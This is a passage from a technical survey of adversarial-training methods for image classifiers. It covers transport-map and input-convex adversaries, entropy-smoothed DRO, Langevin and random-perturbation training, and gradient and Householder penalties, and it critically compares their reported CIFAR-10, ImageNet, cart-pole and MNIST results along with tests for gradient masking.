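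The penalty makes the inner problem concave but does not remove it. The experiments used 15 ascent steps per update, and training took 5 to 10 times as long as ordinary training, comparable to PGD training.

Sinha and colleagues used exponential linear units (ELUs), which are smooth, instead of ReLUs. The gradient of a ReLU network jumps wherever a unit switches on or off, so no finite $\beta$ exists for it.

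Sinha and colleagues tested the method on the MNIST handwritten digits, with a small convolutional network and $\lambda\approx0.37$. The penalised loss was concave for 98% of the training images. For the other 2%, the ascent may have missed a higher peak, so a bound averaged over all the images is not strictly proven. Each baseline, including PGD training, had a perturbation budget equal to the root mean square distance that the penalised adversary had moved the data. Every method classified at least 99% of clean test digits correctly. The penalised method matched or beat the others under small PGD attacks, in both the ℓ2 and ℓ∞ norms, but did worse under large ones. They acknowledge that for small $\lambda$ their method is a heuristic like the rest.

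### A safe price leaves a weak adversary

That weakness follows from the condition on $\lambda$. At a peak, the slope of the loss equals the slope of the penalty, which is $2\lambda$ times the distance moved. If the loss has Lipschitz constant $\Lambda$, the adversary can therefore move an image by at most $\Lambda/(2\lambda)$, which is less than $\Lambda/\beta$ when $\lambda$ is above $\beta/2$. For example, if $\Lambda$ is 1 and the curvature bound $\beta$ is 100, every image moves by less than 0.01, compared with the usual ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10.

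The available bounds make this problem worse for real networks. Abdollahpoorrostam, Cuturi and colleagues (2026), in *Brenier Meets Adversarial Training*, point out that even computing $\Lambda$ exactly is NP-hard, and that upper bounds for AlexNet, an early image classifier, reach about a million. Bounds on curvature are generally no easier to get. Setting $\lambda$ high enough to be safe under such bounds results in something close to ordinary training.

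A useful adversary therefore needs a $\lambda$ far below the threshold. For cross-entropy, the worst-case value usually stays finite at such a $\lambda$, unlike in the $z^2$ example, because the loss grows at most linearly with distance and the penalty eventually exceeds it. But the objective again has many local peaks. One can still run the same gradient ascent from each image, which Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues call particle ascent, but it isn't guaranteed to find the highest peak.

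### One map for all the samples

Their alternative starts by treating the $n$ searches as one. Let $T$ be a transport map, a function that sends each training point to its adversarial version. The adversary's problem is then

$$\max_T\ \frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\Big[L(\theta,T(x_i),y_i)-\lambda\|T(x_i)-x_i\|_2^2\Big]$$

If $T$ can be any function, the problem is unchanged, because $T can still treat every point separately. But, labels aside, the searches differ only in where the penalty is centred, so the best map has a property that the results of separate searches can easily lack.

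The property is cyclical monotonicity. A map has it if no reshuffling of the adversarial points among the training points would reduce the total squared distance. For two points $a$ and $b$ the requirement is

$$\big(T(a)-T(b)\big)\cdot(a-b)\ \ge\ 0$$

so the displacement between the two adversarial points can't run against the displacement between the originals. An optimal map must satisfy this. If a reshuffle shortened the total distance, the adversary could adopt it, produce the same set of adversarial points with the same losses, and pay a smaller penalty. The map would then not have been optimal.

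(The argument treats the loss as a function of the moved point alone. When labels stay fixed, as in classification, exchanging the adversarial images of a cat and a frog also changes their losses, so the property strictly applies only among points with the same label.)

In one dimension, particle ascent preserves the order of the points if its steps are small enough. If two points met, the loss would pull both equally, while the penalties would pull each back towards its own starting point. In two dimensions, points can go around each other. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues give an example with $\lambda=3$ and two hills, a lower one to the upper right and a higher one to the lower left. The point $(-1,1)$ starts nearer the ridge of the lower hill and climbs to $(2.17,\,1.98)$. The point $(1,-1)$ climbs the higher hill and stops at $(-3.96,\,-2.00)$, which reverses their left-to-right order.

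The example's formula for the loss makes it possible to work out what each arrangement is worth to the adversary:

| Arrangement | First point | Second point | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate ascent | 126 | 392 | 518 |
| Exchange the two destinations | 415 | 128 | 543 |
| Send both to the higher hill | 415 | 392 | 807 |

Swapping the destinations restores cyclical monotonicity and gains about 26. Sending the first point to the second point's original destination gains 289, so most of the improvement comes from escaping a poor local peak rather than from avoiding wasted distance.

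Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues measure the waste by the Monge gap, which is the average squared distance the map moves the points minus the smallest average that would produce the same adversarial points. They prove that the adversary falls short of its optimum by at least $\lambda$ times this gap. In the example, this guarantees a shortfall of about 13 per point, while the actual shortfall is at least 145. For losses that are convex in the weights, their bound on how far the trained model is from optimal includes the adversary's average shortfall in full.

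### Reassignment within a batch

Multi-start particle ascent turns the last row of the table into an algorithm. For a batch of $B$ images it works as follows:

1. Start the pool of adversarial points with the images themselves.
2. For each image, pick the point in the pool with the highest loss minus penalty, and restart from there. Several images may pick the same point.
3. Run gradient ascent from all the chosen points in parallel, and put the results back in the pool.
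4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 for a few rounds, then reassign once more and update the weights.

The inner problem remains nonconcave, but the method pools the points found by searching from each image. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues prove that this pool stops changing after finitely many rounds, under some smoothness conditions and if each ascent runs until it converges. They also prove that the result approaches the global optimum as the batch grows, for any positive $\lambda$. That theorem requires data with positive density everywhere, so that a large enough batch has a starting point near every peak. No practical batch comes close to covering a space of 3,072 dimensions.

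Their least-squares test, in which the adversary controls a single number, supports the interpretation of the two-hill example. Particle ascent is already monotone in this test, yet the multi-start version did better.

### Maps from convex networks

The other remedy makes $T$ a neural network with cyclical monotonicity built in. By a classical theorem, a map is cyclically monotone exactly when it is the gradient (or a subgradient) of a convex function $\psi$. The function $\psi(x)=\tfrac12\|x\|_2^2$ gives $T(x)=x$, which leaves every image unchanged. Adding a linear term $v\cdot x$ shifts every image by $v$, and more complicated convex functions move different images in different directions.

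An input-convex neural network is a network whose single output is always a convex function of its input. Each hidden layer has the form

$$h_{k+1}=\sigma\big(e^{W_k}h_k+V_kx+b_k\big)$$

where the program takes the exponential of each weight separately. All the weights on the previous layer are therefore positive. A positively weighted sum of convex functions is convex, and it stays convex after an activation $\sigma$ that is itself convex and never decreases. The direct connections $V_kx$ are linear, so their weights can have either sign. The output layer adds a convex quadratic term, and backpropagation through the network gives the map $T=\nabla\psi$.

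For each batch, training takes several gradient steps on the weights of $\psi$ to strengthen the attack, then one step on the classifier's weights to resist it. This replaces a separate search for each image with one search over the map's weights, which all images share and which carry over from batch to batch. The search is still nonconcave. Since the theorem's converse also holds, the convex form doesn't exclude a cyclically monotone optimum, but a network of limited size may not be able to represent it, and gradient ascent may not find it.

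These networks are also hard to train because positive weights make the signals drift from layer to layer. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues chose initial weights to correct for this drift and started the map close to $T(x)=x$. They found that the rank of the quadratic term limited the adversary more than the network's depth or width.

### Results on CIFAR-10

The main comparison used a ResNet-18, a standard image network, trained for 200 passes over clean CIFAR-10 images and then for 50 more with each robust method at $\lambda=30$. The attacks could change each image by at most 0.5 in ℓ2 norm. The table gives accuracy in per cent. The corruption column averages five severities of noise, blur, weather effects and similar damage. The times are for one pass over the data on four A100 graphics processors.

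| Training method | Clean | PGD | AutoAttack | Corruptions | Seconds per pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 93.12 | 14.76 | 0.20 | 81.92 | – |
| PGD adversarial training | 90.05 | 53.37 | 50.26 | 79.89 | 659 |
| Particle ascent | 90.08 | 52.41 | 48.86 | 79.20 | 1,320 |
| Unconstrained network map | 89.46 | 50.34 | 44.27 | 77.26 | 11,051 |
| Sinkhorn DRO | 90.00 | 53.12 | 49.61 | 79.41 | 6,241 |
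| Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao DRO | 91.03 | 53.28 | 50.37 | 81.10 | 6,396 |
| Multi-start ascent | 91.39 | 55.31 | 54.47 | 83.23 | 3,612 |
| Input-convex map | 91.41 | 58.11 | 57.71 | 82.77 | 4,037 |

The Sinkhorn and Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao methods sample instead of searching, as explained below. The input-convex map had the highest accuracy under both PGD and AutoAttack, and beat PGD training by 7.45 points under AutoAttack. Its accuracy was only 0.4 points lower under AutoAttack than under PGD, which is evidence against obfuscated gradients but doesn't prove their absence, although the paper's wording suggests it does. On two newer sets of natural test images, CIFAR-10.1 and CIFAR-10.2, it beat multi-start ascent by less than 1.3 points and the other robust methods by at least that much. Ordinary training beat all the robust methods on both sets.

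The extra robustness takes much longer to train for. Fifty passes take about 56 hours with the input-convex map and 9 with PGD. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues describe the input-convex method as faster than every other DRO baseline, but in their own table particle ascent takes a third of the time.

One reason for caution about these results is the weak baseline. RobustBench lists a ResNet-18 variant, trained with ordinary PGD at the same ℓ2 budget, with about 68% accuracy under AutoAttack. Every network in the table is at least ten points below that. Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues say they were not trying to build a state-of-the-art pipeline, but the ranking might change with better-tuned training.

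The other concerns the explanation. If no image moves by more than 0.5 and all the images are at least 1 apart, reassigning images to each other's adversarial points can't shorten the total distance, so the map is already cyclically monotone. Except for near-duplicates, CIFAR-10 images are usually much more than 1 apart. At $\lambda=30$, sending an image to an adversarial point 5 away adds a penalty of 750, far more than the cross-entropy loss is likely to gain. Reassignment therefore probably does very little on this dataset. The Monge gap reported for particle ascent is 0.0008, so the guaranteed shortfall in the penalised loss is only 0.024. The multi-start runs also took 30 ascent steps instead of 20 and used a different step-size rule, which may account for much of their lead.

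The input-convex map has a clearer advantage over an unconstrained network of the same depth and width, scoring 57.71% against 44.27% under AutoAttack. The convex structure may explain the gap, but so may the quadratic term and the careful initialisation that came with it.

A smaller experiment trained a ten-class logistic regression on 512 image features from a frozen network, and the adversary acted on these features instead of pixels. The closed form for linear models doesn't cover this case. Classifiers trained with either kind of network map resisted attacks well. Those trained with the input-convex map were slightly more robust at most budgets, while those trained with the unconstrained map lost noticeable accuracy on clean data.

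### Balancing a pole

Sharing should help more when the adversary controls only a few numbers, because a batch can then cover most of the possibilities. In the cart-pole task, a controller pushes a cart left or right to keep a pole upright for up to 1,000 steps. The adversary changes the pole's mass and length, starting from batches of 64 random draws from a fixed range. The table gives the average number of steps before failure at $\lambda=1$. The three harder settings lie outside the training range.

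| Training method | Original | Heavy pole | Short pole | Strong gravity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 186 | 179 | 156 | 158 |
| Unconstrained network map | 228 | 215 | 193 | 193 |
| Sinkhorn DRO | 246 | 216 | 177 | 183 |
| Particle ascent | 342 | 279 | 236 | 238 |
| Fixed-budget adversarial training | 345 | 286 | 240 | 244 |
| Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao DRO | 435 | 338 | 276 | 287 |
| Multi-start ascent | 570 | 426 | 342 | 340 |
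| Input-convex map | 829 | 725 | 562 | 473 |

The differences are much larger than on CIFAR-10, and the same two methods came first and second at $\lambda=0.1$ and $\lambda=0.5$. The standard errors are below 9 steps, but they come from 1,000 test runs of trained controllers, so they don't show how much the result would vary between training runs. Ordinary training also reached only 186 steps in the original setting, on a task that reinforcement learning usually solves easily. Some methods may simply have learned faster within the 100 training rounds.

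### Smoothing the maximum with entropy

Sinkhorn DRO, a method of Wang, Gao and Xie, rewards the adversary for spreading its mass out. Instead of one adversarial point per image, the adversary picks a density $\mu$ over points, and its objective gains $\tau$ times the entropy of $\mu$, which is larger for more spread-out densities. With a fixed price $\lambda$, the best density is

$$\mu(x')\ \propto\ \exp\Big(\frac{L(\theta,x',y)-\lambda\|x'-x\|_2^2}{\tau}\Big)$$

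This is a Gibbs density, which is highest where the loss is high and the penalty low. Up to a constant that doesn't depend on the weights, the adversary's value is

$$\tau\,\log\,\mathbb{E}_{x'}\Big[e^{L(\theta,x',y)/\tau}\Big]$$

where $x'$ is the image plus Gaussian noise of variance $\tau/(2\lambda)$ in each coordinate. An average has replaced the maximum, and as $\tau$ goes to zero the expression returns to the penalised maximum of Sinha and colleagues. In the $z^2$ example with $\lambda=2$, the density is a normal distribution centred on 2 with variance $\tau/2$, and the value is about $2+0.35\tau$. The smoothing doesn't relax the condition on $\lambda$ in that example, since the value is still infinite at $\lambda=1$ and below.

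The average is hard to estimate because rare samples with a very high loss dominate it. Taking the logarithm of a finite sample average also gives a value that is too low on average. Sinkhorn DRO reduces this bias by combining estimates from different sample sizes at random. On CIFAR-10, Abdollahpoorrostam and colleagues found that these estimates varied too much, so they drew samples from the Gibbs density instead, with 20 gradient-guided random steps for each of 8 particles per image. The Sinkhorn row in the CIFAR-10 table therefore describes their adaptation. It took 6,241 seconds per pass, so replacing the maximum with an average doesn't necessarily save computation.

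Wasserstein–Fisher–Rao DRO, by Xu and Zhu, has the same smoothed objective but samples the density by moving a set of interacting particles around each image. In the CIFAR-10 test, which used 32 particles per image, it was slightly more accurate than Sinkhorn DRO on every measure. On cart-pole, it was the strongest method apart from the two new ones.

### Langevin sampling within a fixed budget

Sampling also works with the hard budget of ordinary adversarial training. The largest loss within the budget equals the largest average loss under any density on the allowed perturbations, so we can search for a density instead of a single perturbation. The optimal density puts all its mass on the worst perturbations, so finding it would mean solving the original problem. A sampler instead uses a smoother density $\mu$ that favours high losses.

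In the first chapter of his thesis, Robey (2024), in *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning*, trains networks this way with an algorithm called DALE. It draws perturbations by Langevin steps, which combine a gradient step with random noise. In their basic form they are

$$\delta\ \leftarrow\ \mathrm{proj}\big(\delta+\eta\,\nabla_\delta\log\mu(\delta)+\sqrt{2\eta}\;\xi\big)$$

where $\eta$ is the step size and $\xi$ is standard Gaussian noise. If $\mu$ is proportional to the loss, the gradient of $\log\mu$ points in the same direction as the gradient of the loss. Without the noise, this would be projected gradient ascent. The noise lets the perturbation leave a local peak, so training sees a range of damaging perturbations instead of one.

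DALE also limits the loss on clean data. It minimises the loss on perturbed inputs subject to that limit, which it enforces by adjusting the weight on the clean loss during training. Loosening the limit lowers clean accuracy and raises robust accuracy. Robey reports that DALE improved on earlier methods in both clean and robust accuracy for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10 at an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255. The inner problem becomes an average over a density, but each sample still needs several gradient computations, so a training step takes about as much computation as with PGD.

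### Random perturbations without gradients

A cheaper option is to draw a few random perturbations and train on the worst of them. Gong, Ren and colleagues (2020), in *MaxUp*, do this with $m$ altered copies of each image. Finding the worst copy takes $m$ forward passes, and only that copy needs a backward pass. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\sigma$ per coordinate, the expected training loss is

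$$L(\theta,x,y)+c\,\|\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\|_2+O(\sigma^2)$$

where $c$ grows like $\sigma\sqrt{\log m}$. Training on the average of the copies would have no gradient term, because random increases and decreases cancel to first order.

This is a very weak attack in high dimensions. For $m=4$, $c$ is about $1.03\sigma$. On a CIFAR-10 image, the noise is about $55\sigma$ long, and a perturbation of that length along the gradient would raise the loss by $55\sigma\|\nabla_xL\|_2$ to first order, over 50 times as much. More copies barely help, because $c$ grows slowly with $m$. Gong and colleagues mainly wanted better accuracy on clean data. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, they raised a ResNet-50's accuracy from 78.6% to 78.9% by choosing the worst of several copies altered by an existing augmentation method.

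### Robustness to most perturbations

Probabilistic robustness requires a low loss for all but a small fraction $\rho$ of random perturbations within the budget, so random samples are enough for training. For each training point, the objective is the $(1-\rho)$-quantile of the loss, the level that the loss exceeds with probability at most $\rho$. The second chapter of Robey's thesis develops this as a compromise between average and worst-case performance, with a risk-aware training algorithm and tests on MNIST, CIFAR-10 and SVHN (photographs of house numbers).

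A quantile is awkward to minimise by gradient descent because it depends on the loss at a single level. The usual substitute is the conditional value at risk, the average of the worst fraction $\rho$ of losses:

$$\min_t\ \Big\{t+\frac1\rho\,\mathbb{E}_\delta\big[\max(0,\,L(\theta,x+\delta,y)-t)\big]\Big\}$$

The conditional value at risk (CVaR) is never smaller than the quantile, so keeping it low keeps the quantile low. At $\rho=1$ it is the average loss over random perturbations, and as $\rho$ goes to zero it approaches the worst-case loss. Computing it requires only an average over sampled perturbations and a minimisation over the single number $t$, with no search for the worst perturbation. But a smaller $\rho$ requires more samples, since only a fraction $\rho$ of them affect the result.

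The linear model from the start of the report, with 3,072 weights of size 0.01, shows how much this gives up. Under an ℓ∞ budget of 8/255, the worst perturbation shifts the score by 0.96. A perturbation drawn uniformly from the same budget shifts it by a random amount with a standard deviation of 0.010, because the changes to individual pixels mostly cancel. A margin of 0.023 withstands 99% of random perturbations, and a margin of 0.06 all but about one in a billion. An attacker who knows the weights could change the prediction at either margin with less than a tenth of the budget.

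## Can a penalty on local sensitivity replace the search?

Random perturbations do little harm because their effects on the loss mostly cancel, but a single gradient computation shows which way to move each pixel so that the effects add up. If the allowed perturbation is small enough, the size of that gradient also predicts how much an attack can increase the loss. Training can then penalise this predicted increase instead of running repeated attack steps.

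### The first-order expansion

A small perturbation changes a smooth loss almost linearly, by about $\nabla_xL\cdot\delta$. By the definition of the dual norm, the largest value this can take within the budget is $\varepsilon\|\nabla_xL\|_*$. Therefore

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\ \approx\ L(\theta,x,y)+\varepsilon\,\|\nabla_xL(\theta,x,y)\|_*$$

For an ℓ∞ attack, the dual norm is the ℓ1 norm.

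Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018), in *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, showed that penalising this norm is nearly the same as training on attacked images when ε is small. When each clean image and its attacked copy have equal weight, the average loss is the clean loss plus $\varepsilon/2$ times the dual norm. They also found that gradient norms differed strikingly between training and test images, so a network with small gradient norms on its training images may still be sensitive on new data.

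When the adversary can divide one Wasserstein budget among all $n$ training points, the small-budget approximation of Gao and Chen applies:

$$\max_{Q:\ W_m(Q,\hat P)\le\varepsilon}\mathbb{E}_Q[L]\ \approx\ \frac1n\sum_iL_i+\varepsilon\,\Upsilon,\qquad \Upsilon=\Big(\frac1n\sum_i\|\nabla_xL_i\|_*^{m^*}\Big)^{1/m^*}$$

where $L_i$ is the loss at point $i$ and $1/m+1/m^*=1$. Bartl, Drapeau and colleagues (2020), in *Sensitivity analysis of Wasserstein distributionally robust optimization problems*, proved a general version for orders between 1 and ∞. Bai, Jiang and colleagues (2023), in *Wasserstein distributional robustness of neural networks*, applied it to image classifiers and described the matching attack. It moves point $i$ in its steepest direction by $\varepsilon(\|\nabla_xL_i\|_*/\Upsilon)^{m^*-1}$.

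Suppose two images have gradient norms of 1 and 3. At order ∞ both move by ε, and the average loss rises by 2ε. At order 2 they move by 0.45ε and 1.34ε, and the average loss rises by 2.24ε.

Bartl and colleagues also considered what happens when the model can adapt to each budget. To first order, adapting gives no improvement over the least sensitive of the models that are optimal on clean data, and that model's sensitivity sets the rate at which the lowest achievable worst-case risk rises with the budget. For a very small budget, then, a gradient penalty helps mainly by picking a less sensitive model from among those that fit equally well.

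The distributional formula doesn't necessarily remove the search. Bai, He and colleagues (2025), in *Wasserstein Distributional Adversarial Training for Deep Neural Networks*, used it to fine-tune CIFAR-10 networks from RobustBench against an order-2 adversary. The formula sets each batch's share of the budget, but the program then runs a 20-step attack on the batch. They report that fine-tuning improved robustness to distributional attacks without reducing robustness to ordinary ones. The gains were smaller for networks already trained on at least 20 million synthetic images.

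### Why the estimate is not an upper bound

Both expansions leave out curvature, so the true worst case can be higher or lower than the estimate. Take a one-dimensional logistic model with weight 1 and an input of 2 whose label is $+1$. The loss is $\log(1+e^{-2})\approx0.127$ and its slope has size 0.119. For a budget of 3, the estimated worst-case loss is $0.127+3\times0.119\approx0.485$. The attacker moves the input to $-1$, where the loss is $\log(1+e)\approx1.313$. The estimate is too low because it uses only the slope at the starting point, and the loss gets steeper as the input moves toward $-1$.

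Adding the second-order Taylor term at the starting point raises the estimate to 0.96, which is still too low. A true upper bound requires a limit $\beta$ on the curvature at every point the attacker can reach. With ℓ2 budgets, adding $\beta\varepsilon^2/2$ turns the pointwise estimate into an upper bound, and does the same for the distributional estimate at orders of 2 and above. Here $\beta$ is 1/4 and the bound is 1.61. This $\beta$ is the smoothness constant from the method of Sinha and colleagues, and the bound is impractical for deep networks for the same reasons as that method.

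*Higher-Order Sensitivity Analysis of Wasserstein and Adapted Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization Problems* (Sauldubois, 2026) derives the exact second-order term for distributional adversaries. For an average loss, the theorem assumes that the loss curves downwards at the data, which makes the first-order estimate too high. It also assumes that no single point has positive probability, so it does not apply to a finite training set. Sauldubois notes that Bartl and colleagues had already given a second-order upper bound, which requires a limit on how fast the second derivatives grow.

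### Gradient, curvature and linearity penalties

The oldest of these methods is double backpropagation, which Drucker and LeCun proposed in 1991 to improve accuracy on new data. The program backpropagates once to get the gradient with respect to the input. It then backpropagates through that calculation to find out how the weights affect the gradient's size. Later researchers penalised other measures of local sensitivity:

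| Penalty | Quantity added to the loss | What it requires |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | $\lVert\nabla_xL(x)\rVert$ | One input gradient |
| Jacobian | $\sum_k\lVert\nabla_xf_k(x)\rVert$, over the network's outputs $f_k$ | One input gradient per output |
| Curvature | $\lVert\nabla_xL(x+hv)-\nabla_xL(x)\rVert^2$, for a short step $h$ in direction $v$ | Two input gradients |
| Local linearity | $\max_\delta\lvert L(x+\delta)-L(x)-\delta\cdot\nabla_xL(x)\rvert$ | One input gradient and a short search |
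| Random local linearity | $\lvert aL(x+u)+(1-a)L(x+v)-L(x+au+(1-a)v)\rvert^2$, for random $a$, $u$ and $v$ | Three loss values |

The local-linearity error is the difference between the loss at a perturbed input and its first-order estimate. If $g$ is the largest such error within the budget, the worst-case loss is at most $L+\varepsilon\|\nabla_xL\|_*+g$. But finding $g$ requires another inner maximisation over the same perturbations. In practice, penalising $g$ reduces the number of attack steps but does not eliminate them.

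Seck, Loosli and Canu (2019), in *L 1-norm double backpropagation adversarial defense*, penalised the ℓ1 norm of each output's gradient, because a penalty on the loss gradient has little effect once the network classifies an image well. They also repeated an older objection, that gradient penalties constrain the network only very close to the training examples.

Finlay and Oberman's *Scaleable input gradient regularization for adversarial robustness*, from the same year, replaced the second backpropagation with a finite difference, which estimates the gradient's size from the change in loss over a short step. They trained robust ImageNet models in 33 hours on four consumer graphics cards and called the method competitive with adversarial training. Rodríguez-Muñoz, Wang and Torralba (2024) disagree, writing in *Characterizing Model Robustness via Natural Input Gradients* that no earlier gradient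 penalty had performed competitively on ImageNet.

### Results at ImageNet scale

Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues returned to the simplest penalty, the ℓ1 norm of the loss gradient on clean images, and gave it 1.5 times the weight that the expansion implies. They trained a Swin-B, an image transformer, starting from weights pretrained without attacks. The comparison network used three PGD steps per update at an ℓ∞ budget of 4/255, following a recipe that held the record for robust ImageNet accuracy at the time. The table gives percentage accuracy, under AutoAttack where there is an attack budget.

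| Training method | Clean | 1/255 | 2/255 | 4/255 | Seconds per batch |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 84.19 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.75 |
| Gradient penalty | 77.78 | 72.04 | 66.20 | 51.58 | 1.85 |
| Three-step PGD | 77.20 | 72.46 | 67.38 | 56.12 | 2.94 |

The penalty reached 92% of the robust accuracy of PGD training in 63% of the time. A heavier penalty raised robust accuracy to 52.48% but lowered clean accuracy by about 1.5 points. The comparison at 1/255 and 2/255 somewhat favours the penalty, because PGD training at those budgets might have done better.

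The penalty saves only a little computation because the baseline's search takes just three PGD steps. The penalty needs five passes per batch, counting forward and backward passes separately, while three-step PGD needs eight and ten-step PGD would need 22. One-step training would need only four, but it collapsed partway through when Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues tried it on the same network.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, a small residual network trained with the penalty reached 39.60% accuracy under AutoAttack and 77.74% on clean images, compared with 42.05% and 69.81% when trained with three-step PGD. The baseline is weak, since both AutoAttack figures are below the 44.04% that RobustBench lists for the 2017 method and about 30 points below the best current networks. The results table also gives the baseline's training budget as 4, half the test budget, which is either a misprint or put the baseline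 at a disadvantage. The ImageNet comparison is better evidence because of these problems.

### Why the activation function matters

Earlier gradient penalties may have failed because the networks used ReLUs. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues took a ResNet-50, replaced its ReLUs with smooth activations called GeLUs, and trained both versions on ImageNet with each method:

| Activation | Training method | Clean | AutoAttack, 4/255 |
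|---|---|---|---|
| ReLU | Gradient penalty | 16.94 | 6.82 |
| GeLU | Gradient penalty | 60.34 | 30.00 |
| ReLU | Three-step PGD | 59.46 | 31.60 |
| GeLU | Three-step PGD | 59.34 | 32.64 |

Replacing ReLU with a smooth activation added 23 points of robust accuracy with the gradient penalty, but only one point with PGD. The derivative of the penalty with respect to the weights does not capture the jumps in a ReLU network's input gradient, so a step that should reduce the penalty may increase it. Even with smooth activations, training needed an adaptive optimiser and a low initial learning rate.

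Penalising only the gradient also reduced the loss's curvature. At clean validation images, the Swin-B's average curvature fell from about a million to 0.79, close to the PGD-trained network's 0.75. But along the direction of an attack, the gradient and curvature grew faster in the penalised network than in the PGD-trained one. This fits the results above, where the gap between the two networks widens from 0.4 points at 1/255 to 4.5 at 4/255.

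The gradient's direction also matters. In robust networks, the input gradient is large mainly along the edges of objects. Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues trained a Swin-B to align its gradients with image edges, without penalising the gradients' size. It reached 35.02% accuracy under AutoAttack, far below what the gradient-norm penalty achieves but above the zero of an ordinarily trained network.

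### A penalty without input gradients

In August 2026 Johnson and Rim proposed a penalty for ReLU networks that never differentiates with respect to the input. It uses an expansion that describes each ReLU layer as a reflection:

1. **Rewrite the activation.** Let $z$ be the vector entering a ReLU layer, and $|z|$ the same vector with every entry made positive. The layer's output is $\sigma(z)=(z+|z|)/2$. A reflection turns $z$ into $|z|$, and substituting it gives $\sigma(z)=(I-vv^\top)z$, where $v$ is the unit vector along $z-|z|$. For $z=(3,-4)$, $v$ is $(0,-1)$, and removing the part of $z$ along $v$ leaves $(3,0)$. The formula is exact, but $v$ depends on the input.
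2. **Expand the network.** Multiplying out all the layers gives one affine map that ignores every activation, plus a correction. For a given image, the linear part of this correction responds to at most as many independent input directions as there are ReLU layers.
3. **Read off the directions.** At layer $\ell$, the ReLU changes the vector by $\sigma(z_\ell)-z_\ell$. Multiplying this change by the transposed weight matrices of layers $\ell$ down to 1 gives an input direction $\psi_\ell$. Passing it through the later layers with their activations left out gives an output direction $\phi_\ell$. Both need only values from the forward pass.
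4. **Penalise the response.** For each layer, the program adds $\gamma\phi_\ell$ to the network's output, with $\gamma$ drawn at random between −1 and 1. It then penalises the cross-entropy between the altered prediction and the original one.

Ideally, the penalty would measure how the output changes when the image moves along its most sensitive directions. Finding those directions exactly requires a sum whose number of terms doubles with every extra layer, so Johnson and Rim penalise the output directions instead. They use the input directions $\psi_\ell$ only to test the idea.

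For these tests they used a small convolutional network trained on MNIST without any defence, which has seven such directions in a space of 784 pixels. With a budget of 0.1 times each image's ℓ2 length, AutoAttack succeeded on 28.01% of the test images. Removing the part of each perturbation that lay in the seven-dimensional subspace cut this to 9.20%, while removing the part in a random subspace of the same size cut it only to 25.42%. The random subspace is a weak control because it contains on average under 1% of a perturbation's squared length. Still, most of the successful attacks depended on the seven directions.

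Johnson and Rim then compared the penalty with PGD training at a budget of 0.075. The table gives accuracy under AutoAttack.

| Relative ℓ2 budget | Undefended | Householder penalty | 3-step PGD | 40-step PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 99.10 | 99.20 | 99.17 | 99.16 |
| 0.020 | 98.63 | 98.97 | 98.96 | 99.02 |
| 0.050 | 95.47 | 97.50 | 97.93 | 98.10 |
| 0.100 | 71.47 | 88.47 | 92.75 | 93.69 |
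| 0.150 | 17.54 | 60.33 | 72.53 | 76.03 |

The penalty matches 40-step training up to a budget of 0.012 and 3-step training up to 0.02, and does worse beyond that. Johnson and Rim regard the match as their main result, but it is weak evidence, because even the undefended network keeps 98.63% accuracy at 0.02. Larger budgets are more informative, and at 0.1 the penalty gains 17 points over the undefended network, compared with 22 for 40-step training. The penalty transfers less well to ℓ∞ attacks, scoring 70.05% at a budget of 0.1, against 88.67% for 40-step training.

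One pass over the training data takes 12.7 seconds, compared with about 5 for ordinary training and 110.5 for 40-step PGD. The extra time equals about 2.8 PGD steps. These figures exclude the time spent choosing a model, and Johnson and Rim kept the best of 25 random initialisations by validation accuracy. The forward pass also needs more computation with every ReLU layer, so the saving could shrink or disappear in a deep network. All the experiments are on MNIST.

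Johnson and Rim's penalty is new in that it gets its directions from the network's own structure rather than by random sampling. They claim more broadly that, among methods that drop the search, theirs is new in not needing input gradients, but MaxUp, which trains on the worst of a few random perturbations, doesn't need them either.

### Gradient masking

A network can have small input gradients without being robust. Training may only have obfuscated the gradients, which is also called gradient masking.

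The logistic example shows how a penalty can encourage a model to reduce its slope without becoming more robust. Multiplying the weight by 3 while keeping the input at 2 leaves the boundary between the classes at zero, so exactly the same attacks succeed. But the model becomes more confident, and the slope at the input falls from 0.119 to 0.007. The first-order estimate of the worst-case loss falls from 0.485 to 0.025, while the true value rises from 1.31 to 3.05. With a large enough weight, the computer rounds the slope to zero, and a gradient attack on this loss can't move.

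Several tests can expose masking. A tester can attack without gradients, for instance with AutoAttack's Square attack, which only queries the network's outputs, or transfer perturbations from another network. If either succeeds more often than direct gradient attacks, the gradients are misleading. A tester can also attack a different loss, such as AutoAttack's loss based on ratios of differences between the class scores, which stays the same when all the scores are multiplied by a constant. More attack steps should make little difference once an attack has converged, and accuracy should fall to zero as the perturbation budget grows.

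The ImageNet gradient penalty passed these checks. Doubling the iterations of AutoAttack's gradient-based attacks raised their success rate by only 0.02 points, and adding further attacks and losses raised it by 0.08. The penalised network had 63.59% accuracy against perturbations transferred from the PGD-trained network, compared with about 54% under a direct PGD attack. By contrast, when the one-step training run on the same architecture collapsed, the network at one point had 52% accuracy against the one-step attack it trained on, but 9.78% against 100 steps of PGD.

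The Householder penalty passed a narrower set of tests. At a budget of 0.075, the network had 94.94% accuracy under direct attack, 97.28% under perturbations from a second network trained the same way, and 98.47% under perturbations from the undefended network. The two transfer tests are not very demanding, since a second network with the same penalty may have the same masked gradients, and perturbations made for an undefended network often fail against a defended one. Perturbations from a PGD-trained network would have been a harder test.

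## Can a provable upper bound on the loss replace the search?

Gradient masking is possible because an attack, or a slope measured at one point, can underestimate the worst-case loss. Certified training avoids this by minimising a quantity $\bar L$ that is never below the worst-case loss:

$$\max_{\|\delta\|\le\varepsilon}L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\ \le\ \bar L(\theta,x,y)$$

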